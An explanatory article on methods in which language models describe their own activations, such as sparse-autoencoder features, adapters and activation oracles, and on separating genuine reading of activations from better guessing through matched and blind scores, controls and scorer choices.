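# Testing whether larger language models explain themselves better or only guess better

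## How models describe their own activations, and why a rising score is ambiguous

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold much of what the model has inferred about the text but are unreadable to people. Since 2024, several research groups have fed activations back into a language model, often the one that produced them, and prompted it to describe them in ordinary English. Larger models tend to get higher scores for their descriptions, but the score alone does not distinguish between two possible explanations: they may be better at reading their own activations, or they may only be better at guessing what such descriptions usually look like.

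### Activations, features and labels

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This starting vector is the token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters that many of these experiments use, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total after layer ℓ as

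h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two modules. The running total is the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is its value at one layer for one token.

Reading an activation entry by entry reveals little, because single units often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model encodes many more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction φ that responds to some recognisable kind of input, and the product φ·h measures how strongly it is present in an activation h. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of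 a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and could be described well as "city names".

The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D, which rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. Each entry of z has its own decoder vector, with the same number of dimensions as h, and this vector is the feature's direction. One public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for each layer. Barez and colleagues note that retraining an SAE from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its features, so they are best not treated as a fixed inventory of the model's concepts.

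An SAE produces feature directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. Li and colleagues describe a stricter version. A second model, the simulator, uses each candidate description to predict where the feature should be active, and the procedure keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

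Labels then serve as training data and often as the answer key, though many are poor. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, learned that the labels they were comparing against, taken from the public site Neuronpedia, had been written by GPT-3.5, a weak model that saw only a few passages per feature. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, note that 51 different features share the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet".

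### One self-description, step by step

One of those 51 features responds to event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. Pepper and colleagues use the following procedure to get the model itself to describe this feature, without using any example texts.

1. Take the feature's decoder vector and divide it by its length, so that only the direction remains.
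2. Multiply it by a chosen number, the scale, which sets how strong the signal will be.
3. Write a prompt that asks: What is the meaning of "X"? Then begin the model's reply on its behalf with the words: The meaning of "X" is, followed by an opening quotation mark. X is a placeholder token with no meaning of its own.
4. Run the model on this prompt, but put the vector where the embedding of X would have been.
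5. Let the model continue the sentence, one token at a time, until it closes the quotation mark.

The model processes the vector as if it were the embedding of an unfamiliar word, and the half-finished sentence leads it to supply a definition. Only the vector connects the prompt to the feature, so anything the description gets right about this feature in particular must come from the vector or from luck.

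The procedure's success is somewhat surprising, because the vector comes from the middle of the network, often layer 19 of 32, and is inserted at the very bottom, where the model has only ever received word embeddings. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who developed the method for SAE features, inserted it at layer 2 and report that the embedding layer works as well. Their main difficulty was choosing the scale. If it was too low, the model produced a range of contradictory definitions, and if it was too high, the definitions became generic. In Pepper and colleagues' example, the untrained model defined the event-handler feature as a small hill at scale 1, an alarm or notification system at scale 2 and a formal meeting at scale 3. All three read like dictionary entries, so a fluent definition is not evidence that the model has extracted any information from the vector.

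### Untrained prompts, adapters and fine-tuned explainers

From here on, the target is the model whose activations are described, and the explainer is the model that writes the description. Methods differ mainly in how much training the explainer gets for this task.

SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, involve no training. SelfIE is essentially the procedure above. Patchscopes is more general and lets researchers choose the prompt, layer and position. One of its prompts reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and the vector is inserted at the question mark so that the model continues the pattern by naming whatever the vector encodes. Both methods have the weakness already seen in the examples of the hill and the formal meeting. The model was not trained on inputs containing foreign vectors, and Barez and colleagues warn that important parts of the original content may get distorted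 or lost.

An adapter is a small trained map that prepares the vector before insertion, while the language model itself stays frozen. The simplest useful one in Pepper and colleagues' work is

f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b a vector of the same length as h. For Llama-3.1-8B this makes 4,097 trainable numbers. Training shows the adapter many pairs of vector and label and adjusts α and b until the frozen model becomes more likely to produce the label. The two terms do different work. The term αh changes from feature to feature, whereas b is identical for all of them and behaves like an invisible instruction added to every prompt. Pepper and colleagues attribute to b about 85 percent of their best adapter's improvement in validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels of features kept out of the training. This need not mean that the descriptions are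 mostly guesswork, since an instruction can help the model make use of the vector that comes with it. But b cannot contain any information about a particular feature.

The remaining methods fine-tune the explainer's own weights. Li and colleagues do this with SAE labels, again inserting the vector at the embedding layer. LatentQA, from 2024, uses questions and answers. Its developers record the target's activations while the target processes an instruction, such as to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, and train the explainer to answer questions about how the assistant will behave. Activation oracles extend this to many kinds of question. In Anthropic's description, the oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, and the activations are added to its residual stream at those positions, early in the network. Its training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about the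 source text and predicting the words just before or after the token that produced the activation. The prediction task needs no human labels, but it also teaches the oracle to reconstruct the source text, and the oracle may then answer questions from that reconstruction. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, give this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and add that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers.

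Natural language autoencoders are trained mostly without reference answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbalizer receives the activation h in place of a special token's embedding and writes a text z. A reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone, and training minimises the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction. A text that carries more of the activation's content should allow a better reconstruction. But the verbalizer still starts out biased toward certain kinds of text. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tune it on summaries written by another model, and the style of those summaries persists to the end. The standard prompt, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*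 (2026) reproduces, also fixes the form of the answer by asking for two or three text snippets.

Some of these methods are closer to self-explanation than others. With a frozen model and an adapter, the explainer and the target are the same network. A fine-tuned explainer usually starts as a copy of the target, then diverges from it during training. Li and colleagues call their models self-explaining but acknowledge that they use the term in a looser sense. Barez and colleagues consider such explainers technically separate models, though they grant that the boundary is blurry.

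Concept injection, which Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025, tests whether a model notices a change in its own processing. To make a vector for a concept, researchers run the model on a prompt about the concept and on a neutral prompt, then subtract the second activation from the first. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) gives the injection as h′ = h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α its strength; the vector is added just before the question begins and for the tokens that follow. The prompt has no placeholder to mark where the vector is. In a version printed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the experimenter tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected "thought" and asks whether this is one of them and, if so, which concept it concerns. Detecting the injection is separate from naming the concept, and a model can appear to detect an injection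 without noticing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the researcher Godet's concern that injection may push a model towards "yes" on any question it would normally answer with "no".

### Four causes of a rising score

Suppose a researcher runs the same self-explanation method on a model with 7 billion parameters and on one with 70 billion, and the larger model's descriptions score higher. The score might measure agreement with the labels, or how well a description predicts when the feature is active. In either case, the comparison changes both the target and the explainer, because they are the same model. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that larger models do better at nearly every task, so a rising score "would prove little on its own". There are at least four possible explanations for the increase.

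A larger model may score higher because it reads the vector better: it extracts more of what the vector encodes, and its descriptions follow the vector more closely. This is the cause that would justify saying that larger models explain themselves better. For example, where the smaller model could identify a feature only as related to programming, the larger one distinguishes event handlers from loops.

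A larger model may well learn typical labels more thoroughly, which could raise its score even when it is guessing. Kharlapenko and colleagues quote a definition that their method produced when the scale was too high: "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". That fits nearly every feature that responds to a word, so a lenient grader might often give it partial credit. An explainer that had learned to write "The assistant should complete a code snippet" whenever it was in doubt would match 51 labels exactly without being able to tell those features apart. For example, if a small model scored 40 with the right vector and 15 by guessing, and a large one scored 60 and 35, guessing would account for the whole rise.

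**More world knowledge.** A model that gets only a hint from the vector can fill in the rest from what it learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers did this badly. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentioned. An explainer with better knowledge of the dynasty would guess the right king more often, so its score would rise even though it extracted no more information from the activation. Anthropic has a similar concern that a target may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and that the oracle may then make the inference itself and attribute it to the target. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that explainers often report knowledge stored in their own weights instead of the target's.

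Knowledge also changes the target, which makes this cause harder to classify than the others. Pepper and colleagues built a set of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, including "Left Ginza", part of the Mandaean scripture. The model that wrote their topic descriptions sometimes mistook it for a district of Tokyo. A small target with the same confusion has no activation for the scripture, so its explainer can't find one, however well it reads. A larger target that knows the book does have an activation to find. Its explainer's higher score is legitimate, in a way, but gives little evidence about whether reading has improved.

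**Clearer writing.** Every scoring method uses only the finished text, so a correct but badly worded description is scored as a poor one. The event-handler feature may be an example. At scale 2, the untrained model described a system "that detects and reports a specific event", which is arguably close to the truth but suggests a physical alarm. When Pepper and colleagues had texts written to fit this description, only 17 percent activated the feature, compared with 98 percent or more for descriptions from a trained adapter that mentioned code. The score would be the same whether the untrained model had picked up part of the meaning and worded it badly or the resemblance was a coincidence.

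These causes can't all be detected the same way. A model can guess typical labels without the vector, so an experimenter can detect guessing by removing the correct vector and measuring how much of the score remains. World knowledge and good prose often raise the score by helping the model make more of a weak hint from the vector. Removing the vector also removes the hint, so the score drops just as it would if the model had been reading the vector well. A large gap between the scores with and without the correct vector therefore shows that the vector matters, but not whether a larger model reads it better or does more with the same reading.

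### Privileged access and mere dependence

Much of the interest in self-explanation comes from the idea that a model might be in a special position to describe itself, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger as an example. A person knows whether they are hungry without consulting any evidence, while everyone else has to go by their face, their words or a measurement. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot.

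The practical meaning of privileged access depends on who the observer is, and the literature has not settled on one. Aoki and colleagues choose an observer who has only the model's input and output texts. They count a quantity as privileged if the model can recover it reliably, because its internal states encode it, and this observer cannot. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model's process to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In *Looking Inward* (2024), the observer is a second model trained on descriptions of the first one's behaviour. Li and colleagues compare the target with other models given the same training and the same activations, and hypothesise that the target will explain itself more accurately than they do. An explainer could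 easily pass the first test and fail the last. If an activation contains information that the text does not reveal, a model that reads the activation beats an observer who has only the text, even if any other model could have read the activation just as well.

A much weaker claim is that a description depends on the activation, so that a different activation would have led to a different description. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a similar "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires an accurate report and a causal path from the internal state to that report. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows the subject the reading when they wake up. The subject then correctly reports having a fever, and the report depends causally on the state of their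 body, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

An explainer's description of an activation must at least depend on that activation to count as a reading of it. But dependence doesn't show that reading the activation required this particular model. A 70-billion-parameter model could read its own activations far better than a 7-billion-parameter model reads its own, and still have no privileged access to them, if an unrelated model of the same size would have read them equally well.

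## What to measure, and how to score a description

An experimenter can measure how much descriptions depend on the activations by scoring the same explainer twice. The matched score M(N), for a model of size N, is the average score of its descriptions when it receives the correct activations. The blind score B(N) is the average it reaches without them, for instance when it receives some other feature's vector and can only guess what descriptions usually say. The difference is the activation gain:

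G(N) = M(N) − B(N).

If larger models read their activations better, G should grow with N. A rising M is not enough, because B may have risen just as fast. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model size | Matched score M | Blind score B | Activation gain G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 70B | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Rise | 20 | 17 | 3 |

Of the 20-point rise in the matched score, 17 points come from better guessing and only 3 from the activation gain, G. A chart of the matched score alone would hide this and look like strong evidence. Even the 3-point rise in G could come from more world knowledge or clearer writing. Growth in G is necessary but not sufficient to show that larger models explain themselves better.

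### How a ceiling can change the verdict

The 70B model in the example has less room to improve on its guesses. If the best reachable score C is 100, guessing leaves the 7B model 75 points to gain from the vector, and it gains 15 of them. The 70B model has 58 points left and gains 18. The ceiling-adjusted gain expresses this as a share:

(M − B) / (C − B).

It is 0.20 for the 7B model and 0.31 for the 70B model, so the larger model now looks much better at reading. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses a formula of the same form to compare results across tasks that differ in difficulty.

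The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose guessing alone scores B, and reading the vector recovers a share r of what guessing missed, C − B. Then M = B + r(C − B), and solving for r gives the ratio above. This assumes that reading works equally well on features that are hard to guess and features that are easy to guess. If an explainer mostly reads features it could have guessed anyway, the ratio understates how often it reads successfully.

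The adjusted and unadjusted gains can also move in opposite directions. If the 70B model's blind score were 47 instead of 42, its gain would be 13, lower than the 7B model's 15, but its adjusted gain would be 0.25, higher than the 7B model's 0.20. The ceiling may also differ between sizes, for example because the smaller target has never learned many of the concepts in the test. If the ceilings were 50 for the 7B model and 90 for the 70B model, with the original scores, the gain would rise from 15 to 18 while the adjusted gain would fall from 0.60 to 0.38.

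C is rarely known. The reference labels could be used to set it, but they may not be the best descriptions available. When Li and colleagues scored labels by how well they predicted a feature's activity, the reference labels got 43.3 and a fine-tuned explainer got 45.1. With C set to 43.3, that explainer's adjusted gain would be above 1. The adjusted gain also becomes unstable when B is close to C, because a small error in either is then large compared with the difference between them. It is safer to publish M, B and the assumed C for every model size, and to treat the result as unsettled if only one version of the gain grows.

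### Gain in log-loss

Explainers that learn from labels already compute half of a gain during training. Their training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label when they receive the vector. Subtracting the log-probability of the same label without the vector gives a version of activation gain that needs no separate scorer:

G_log = average over features of [log p(label | vector) − log p(label)].

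This version gives little credit for common labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vector raises the probability of "event handlers in code" from 0.001 to 0.05, so the logarithm of the ratio is about 3.9. If another vector raises the probability of "The assistant should complete a code snippet" from 0.05 to 0.10, the result is 0.7, because the explainer was already likely to write that. A judge that compared each description with its label could give both full marks.

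The blind term has to come from an explainer that has learned the labels' style equally well. With enough features, the average above equals

I − (loss from imperfect reading) + (loss from imperfect guessing),

where I is the mutual information between labels and vectors, a measure of how much the vector reveals about the label. A poor guesser makes the last term large and inflates the gain. This makes the losses that Pepper and colleagues report hard to interpret as gains. Their validation loss falls from 4.83 when they insert the vector unchanged to 1.79 with the adapter αh + b, and to 1.62 with their best adapter. That fall combines learning how labels sound with reading the vectors. An adapter trained with b alone would provide the missing blind term, but their comparison of adapters does not include one.

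Log-loss rewards the exact wording of the label, so a correct paraphrase scores poorly, and it treats any error in the label as correct. Per-token averages are also misleading when two models split the same label into different numbers of tokens. Summing over the whole label avoids this.

### Forced choice

A forced-choice test fixes the blind score in advance. The experimenter draws k features and picks one at random for the explainer to describe. A chooser then has to identify which of the k features was described. The chooser could be a simulator that uses the description to predict where the feature should be active, then selects the feature whose real activity best fits that prediction.

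If the description does not depend on the vector, the chooser will be right with probability 1/k. This holds however fluent the description is and however much the explainer knows about typical labels, because each of the k vectors was equally likely to be the source. With k = 10, chance accuracy is 10 percent for both a 7B model and a 70B model. A rise in accuracy with size therefore can't come from better blind guessing, though it could come from better use of a weak hint.

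The difficulty of the test depends on the alternatives. Among ten random features, "something to do with code" may be enough to identify the right one. A choice among the 51 features that share the code-snippet label would show whether the explainer can distinguish event handlers from other kinds of code. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source pipeline for labelling and scoring SAE features in July 2024, proposed a related check that tests a description against features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. The alternatives should be about equally similar to the right feature at every model size, because a larger SAE may contain closer neighbours, which would make the test harder for the larger model.

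### What each scorer rewards

Most published results use neither log-loss nor forced choice. They score free-form descriptions, and the scoring method affects both M and B.

The most direct method is to have a language model judge how well the description matches the label. Li and colleagues' judge scores descriptions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it agreed with human ratings 81.25 percent of the time. This method rewards matching the label even when the label is poor. The event-handler feature is an extreme case. When Pepper and colleagues had a model write texts to fit its code-snippet label, only 2 percent activated the feature. A description that copied this label would get full marks from the judge, while an accurate one about event listeners would probably lose some. Other features also had poor labels. Among 4,541 held-out features of the same SAE, 30 had labels that never produced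 an activating text, however they were paraphrased, although at least one self-generated description succeeded ten times out of ten.

Simulator scoring uses the feature's actual behaviour in place of the label. The score is the correlation between the feature's real activity and the activity that a simulator predicts from the description. Its main bias is that it penalises overly broad descriptions only slightly. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description mentions only the word "stop", the simulator predicts activity on every "stop", but the correlation can stay high. The method is also expensive. In 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini at $4,700, compared with $125 for the simpler methods below.

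The choice between a judge and a simulator can greatly change how much training seems to help. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the judge gave the untrained method 40.1, using the best of five scales for each feature, and the fine-tuned explainer 76.2. The labels score 100 with the judge by definition. With the simulator, the untrained method scored 36.4, the fine-tuned explainer 45.1, and the labels 43.3. So the untrained descriptions reached 40 percent of the labels' score with the judge and 84 percent with the simulator. A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches the explainer what labels are usually like, which helps it match them more than it helps anyone predict the feature.

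In detection scoring, a judge model reads the description and a set of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, with both strong and weak activations, and 20 random non-activating ones. Pepper and colleagues summarise the answers as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that really activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating passages that the judge accepts). With 50 activating and 20 other passages, a description so vague that the judge always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.83, and with equal numbers it would still have 0.67. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without its blind score. EleutherAI instead reports balanced accuracy, which would be 50 percent in both cases.

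Fuzzing is a version of detection for single tokens. The experimenter marks certain tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing takes little compute, but its scores may depend on a description's wording as much as on its meaning. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that the scores of individual features changed considerably when only the phrasing of the description changed.

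Generation scoring works in the opposite direction. A model writes short texts that should fit the description, and the experimenter runs the target on them to see whether the feature becomes active. Pepper and colleagues count a text as a hit if the feature is active on any token after the marker that begins the text, and the hit rate is the share of texts that are hits. A description can score well by identifying something that reliably activates the feature, even if it omits much of the feature's range. For the "stop" feature, texts that all contained "don't stop" would score perfectly without testing whether "won't" also activates the feature. The blind score matters here too, because a feature that is active in almost any conversation will produce hits for almost any description.

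Retrieval by embedding suits vectors that encode a known topic. An embedding model turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Pepper and colleagues prepared a document for each of their 50,000 or so Wikipedia topics, containing the title and several paraphrases, and checked whether the description lay closest to the document for the correct topic. With Llama-3.1-8B, their best adapter succeeded on 82.9 percent of held-out topics, and the untrained method on 0.04 percent. This is effectively a forced choice with a very large k, since a description that ignored the vector would match the right topic about once in 50,000 attempts at any model size. The test rewards details that single out one topic, and world knowledge can help a great deal with these. For example, "a nineteenth-century German poet" would probably fail where "the author of Die Lorelei"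 would succeed.

### Broad labels for detection, specific labels for generation

Pepper and colleagues found that detection and generation often select different descriptions of the same feature. For each feature of Llama-3.3-70B that they tested, their adapter wrote six candidates, and they chose the best one separately by each method. These are some of the largest disagreements, with the F1 score and hit rate of each label:

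| Best label for detection | F1 | Hit rate | Best label for generation | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0.00 | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" | 0.86 | 0.00 | "Windows operating system release history and timeline" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
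| "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" | 0.86 | 0.00 | "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library …" | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "Numerical values and quantities" | 0.76 | 0.10 | "The assistant is providing a numbered list or sequence" | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Pepper and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a feature has a core of inputs that activate it strongly and a periphery of related inputs that do so less reliably. A broad label covers the periphery, which helps a judge recognise more of the activating passages, while a specific label directs the text-writing model to the core. They picked these cases from 1,000 features per adapter for their large disagreement, so the table shows the direction of the disagreement but not its usual size.

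The scale of the inserted vector also matters. Among the 20 features with the largest disagreement for each adapter, the best label for generation came from a higher scale than the best label for detection in 17 cases. At low scales, the adapter's constant term b influences the output more than the feature's own vector does, and the label becomes more generic. Descriptions that contain less information from the vector therefore tend to score better on detection. They still have to name the right broad category, but an explainer can guess that more easily than the name of a CMake variable. Two experiments could use the same explainer and get different activation gains for this reason alone.

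### Choosing the best of several descriptions

The best scale varies between features, so experimenters often generate several descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. This inflates the result. Suppose an experimenter scores six identical copies of a description, each on ten texts, and the description's true hit rate is 50 percent. The scores would differ by chance, and the highest would average about 70 percent.

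Pepper and colleagues avoid this by scoring in two phases. They score all six candidates with one random seed and keep the winner, then score the winner again with a fresh seed and report only the new result. In one experiment across all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they used a method that needed less compute and had no second phase. They warn that its hit rates are inflated and not comparable with their others.

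The inflation may differ between the models being compared. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a similar problem with descriptions of single weights. Scores were closer to chance on new text than on the text used to write the descriptions. The drop was larger for ordinary models than for models whose weights are mostly zero, so the gap between the two kinds was wider on new text.

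A fresh seed removes the luck in the scoring but not the benefit of having several attempts. The selection step uses the real feature to pick the best description, so even an explainer without the vector can score higher with six different guesses. In Pepper and colleagues' baselines on the 70B model, six copies of the original label had a hit rate of 50.0 percent. Selecting the best of the original label and five paraphrases raised it to 60.4 percent, although nobody had used the vector to write the paraphrases. On the 8B model, the same change raised the hit rate from 50.8 to 56.1 percent. A fair blind score therefore needs the same number of candidates and the same selection procedure as the matched score.

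### High scores for untrained networks

Scores can also rise with size because the features become easier to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the models as they were before any training. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 100 features per SAE from example texts, then performed the fuzzing and detection tests.

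They measured AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, and on the 6.9B model the fuzzing curves overlapped. As a control, they also gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. This left no stable connection between words and activations, and the scores dropped to near chance.

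Random networks still receive real text, and each word still produces a consistent activation. One feature of the untrained 6.9B model fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about instructors or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to label but involves no learned concept. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, as the entropy

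H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. H is zero if the feature fires on a single token. In the trained models it increased in later layers, and some features combined high entropy with a high score. In the random ones it tended to stay lower. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, only that average scores can fail to show the difference.

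The most detailed reply is an appendix to *SAEBench*, which repeats the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did only slightly better than SAEs for the random one on automated labelling, but much better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept. *SAEBench* suggests that the results may differ partly because it used detection, while Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing. That can't be the whole explanation, since Heap and colleagues' detection curves were also similar for trained and random networks. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline.

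Later experiments found similar results. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though the SAE's features did not recur when it was retrained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated labelling, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

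Heap and colleagues found that the AUROC rose with model size for the random networks as well. They suspect that larger SAEs have more specific features, which makes the tests easier. They didn't test self-explanation, but more specific features could make those tests easier too, and the activation gain would not correct for it. An explainer without the vector can't guess that a feature fires on "trainers", so a larger share of such features could raise M and leave B unchanged. Comparing features of similar entropy would reduce the problem.

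### When the scorer grows with the model

In Pepper and colleagues' tests on SAE features, the model under study also does the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each write the texts for their own generation scores and judge their own detection tests. The difference between the two models' scores therefore includes any difference in how well they write texts on request and classify passages. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanation changed with the size of the scoring model.

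Subtracting the blind score does not solve this. If explainers of both sizes have a true gain of 25 points, but a 7B scorer detects only 60 percent of it and a 70B scorer 72 percent, the measured gains are 15 and 18 points. These are the same gains as in the first example, and here the whole rise comes from the scorer.

The solution is to use one fixed scorer for all sizes, as Heap and colleagues did. For generation scoring, one fixed model can write the texts for every explainer, so the target is needed only to check whether the feature is active. Pepper and colleagues' retrieval test, which they used to compare models from 7B to 72B, already has a fixed scorer because it uses the same embedding model throughout.

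### How certain is the gain?

A rise of 3 points may be noise. The simplest way to check is to resample the features. From n tested features, the experimenter draws n at random with replacement, recalculates M, B and G, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the G values gives an interval for G. Features that share a label should be drawn together, since 51 features with the same label are not 51 independent tests.

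Matched and blind scores should come from the same features and the same passages. The standard error of the gain is then

s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences m_i − b_i between the two scores for each feature i. Some features are easy to score well on with or without the vector, and taking differences removes much of that variation. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues both use paired tests to compare methods. Pairing across model sizes is harder, because a 7B and a 70B model have different SAE features. It is possible with Wikipedia topics, which are the same for every model.

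Suppose the gains of 15 and 18 in the invented example each have a standard error of 1.5 points and come from separate sets of features. The standard error of their difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. The 95 percent interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 7, so the data are compatible with no improvement. If each standard error came from 1,000 features, raising the lower end of the interval to zero would take nearly twice as many per model. A rise of 20 points in the matched score would be beyond doubt with far fewer features, so a researcher could easily be confident about that rise without knowing whether the gain, which is the quantity that matters, had improved.

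Averages are also more reliable than scores for single features. Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features. When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same texts, this share was 0.18 for detection on Pythia-160M, 0.07 for detection on the larger Apertus-8B, and about zero for simulator scores. Yet the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. An experiment may therefore show that a larger model has a higher average gain without showing which features it reads better.

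Resampling features does not capture chance variation between training runs, so the explainer or adapter should be trained several times at every size, with different random seeds. Pepper and colleagues list a single seed in their training settings. Heap and colleagues repeated their measurements with five seeds, but only for the smallest model.

The experimenter should also train more than one SAE on each model, using different seeds, especially if they select features by importance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, 56 percent of the top 50 recurred, compared with 38 percent in Llama-3.1-70B.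 A comparison of those two models on their most important features would therefore depend partly on which SAEs happened to be trained.

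## Zero, random and shuffled activations

The blind score B depends on how the experimenter withholds the correct activation. An explainer writes different descriptions when it receives no signal, noise, or another feature's vector, and their scores can differ enough to change the conclusion about whether a larger model explains itself better or only guesses better. The table lists the main controls, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

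| Control | What the explainer receives | What a higher matched score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | No signal | The prompt and the adapter's constant term produced the whole score |
| Mean vector | The average of all test vectors | Whatever all activations have in common was enough |
| Random vector | Noise as long as the real vector | Any signal of that strength would have worked |
| Shuffle across all features | Another feature's vector | Typical descriptions fit typical features by chance |
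| Shuffle within a group | The vector of another feature from the same layer, topic or frequency band | The explainer recognised only the group |
| Training on shuffled pairs | The correct vector, after training on mismatched labels | Knowing how labels usually read was enough |

Everything else should stay as in the matched run, including the prompt, the scales, the number of candidates and the scorer.

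### Zero and mean vectors

To run the zero-vector control, the experimenter inserts a vector of zeros in place of the feature's vector. The adapter αh + b then outputs b alone, so the description shows what the constant term produces by itself. Pepper and colleagues tried this with five adapters and printed the most probable description from each:

| Description of the zero vector | Training labels | Model |
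|---|---|---|
| "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire" | Wikipedia topics | Qwen-2.5-14B |
| "the 1960s British rock band that pioneered psychedelic rock" | Wikipedia topics | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" | Wikipedia topics | Llama-3.1-8B |
| "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" | SAE labels (Goodfire) | Llama-3.1-8B |
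| "references to specific locations and their characteristics" | SAE labels (Llama Scope) | Llama-3.1-8B |

Adapters trained on SAE labels produce broad categories, and those trained on Wikipedia produce specific topics. When Pepper and colleagues sampled more descriptions, the Llama adapter for Wikipedia tended to produce descriptions of Russian culture, the 7B Qwen adapter music, and the 14B Qwen adapter science and history. The two Qwen adapters were trained on the same topics but guess differently, so an experimenter can't reuse a blind score from one model size at another.

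A zero vector doesn't necessarily produce the guess that would score best. A description of the composer of Eugene Onegin is right for only one topic in about 50,000, so it would score almost nothing in the retrieval test. A description of an assistant listing options could plausibly fit many features. Pepper and colleagues don't score either description, so their zero-vector outputs show what the adapters have learned to expect but not how many points those expectations would earn.

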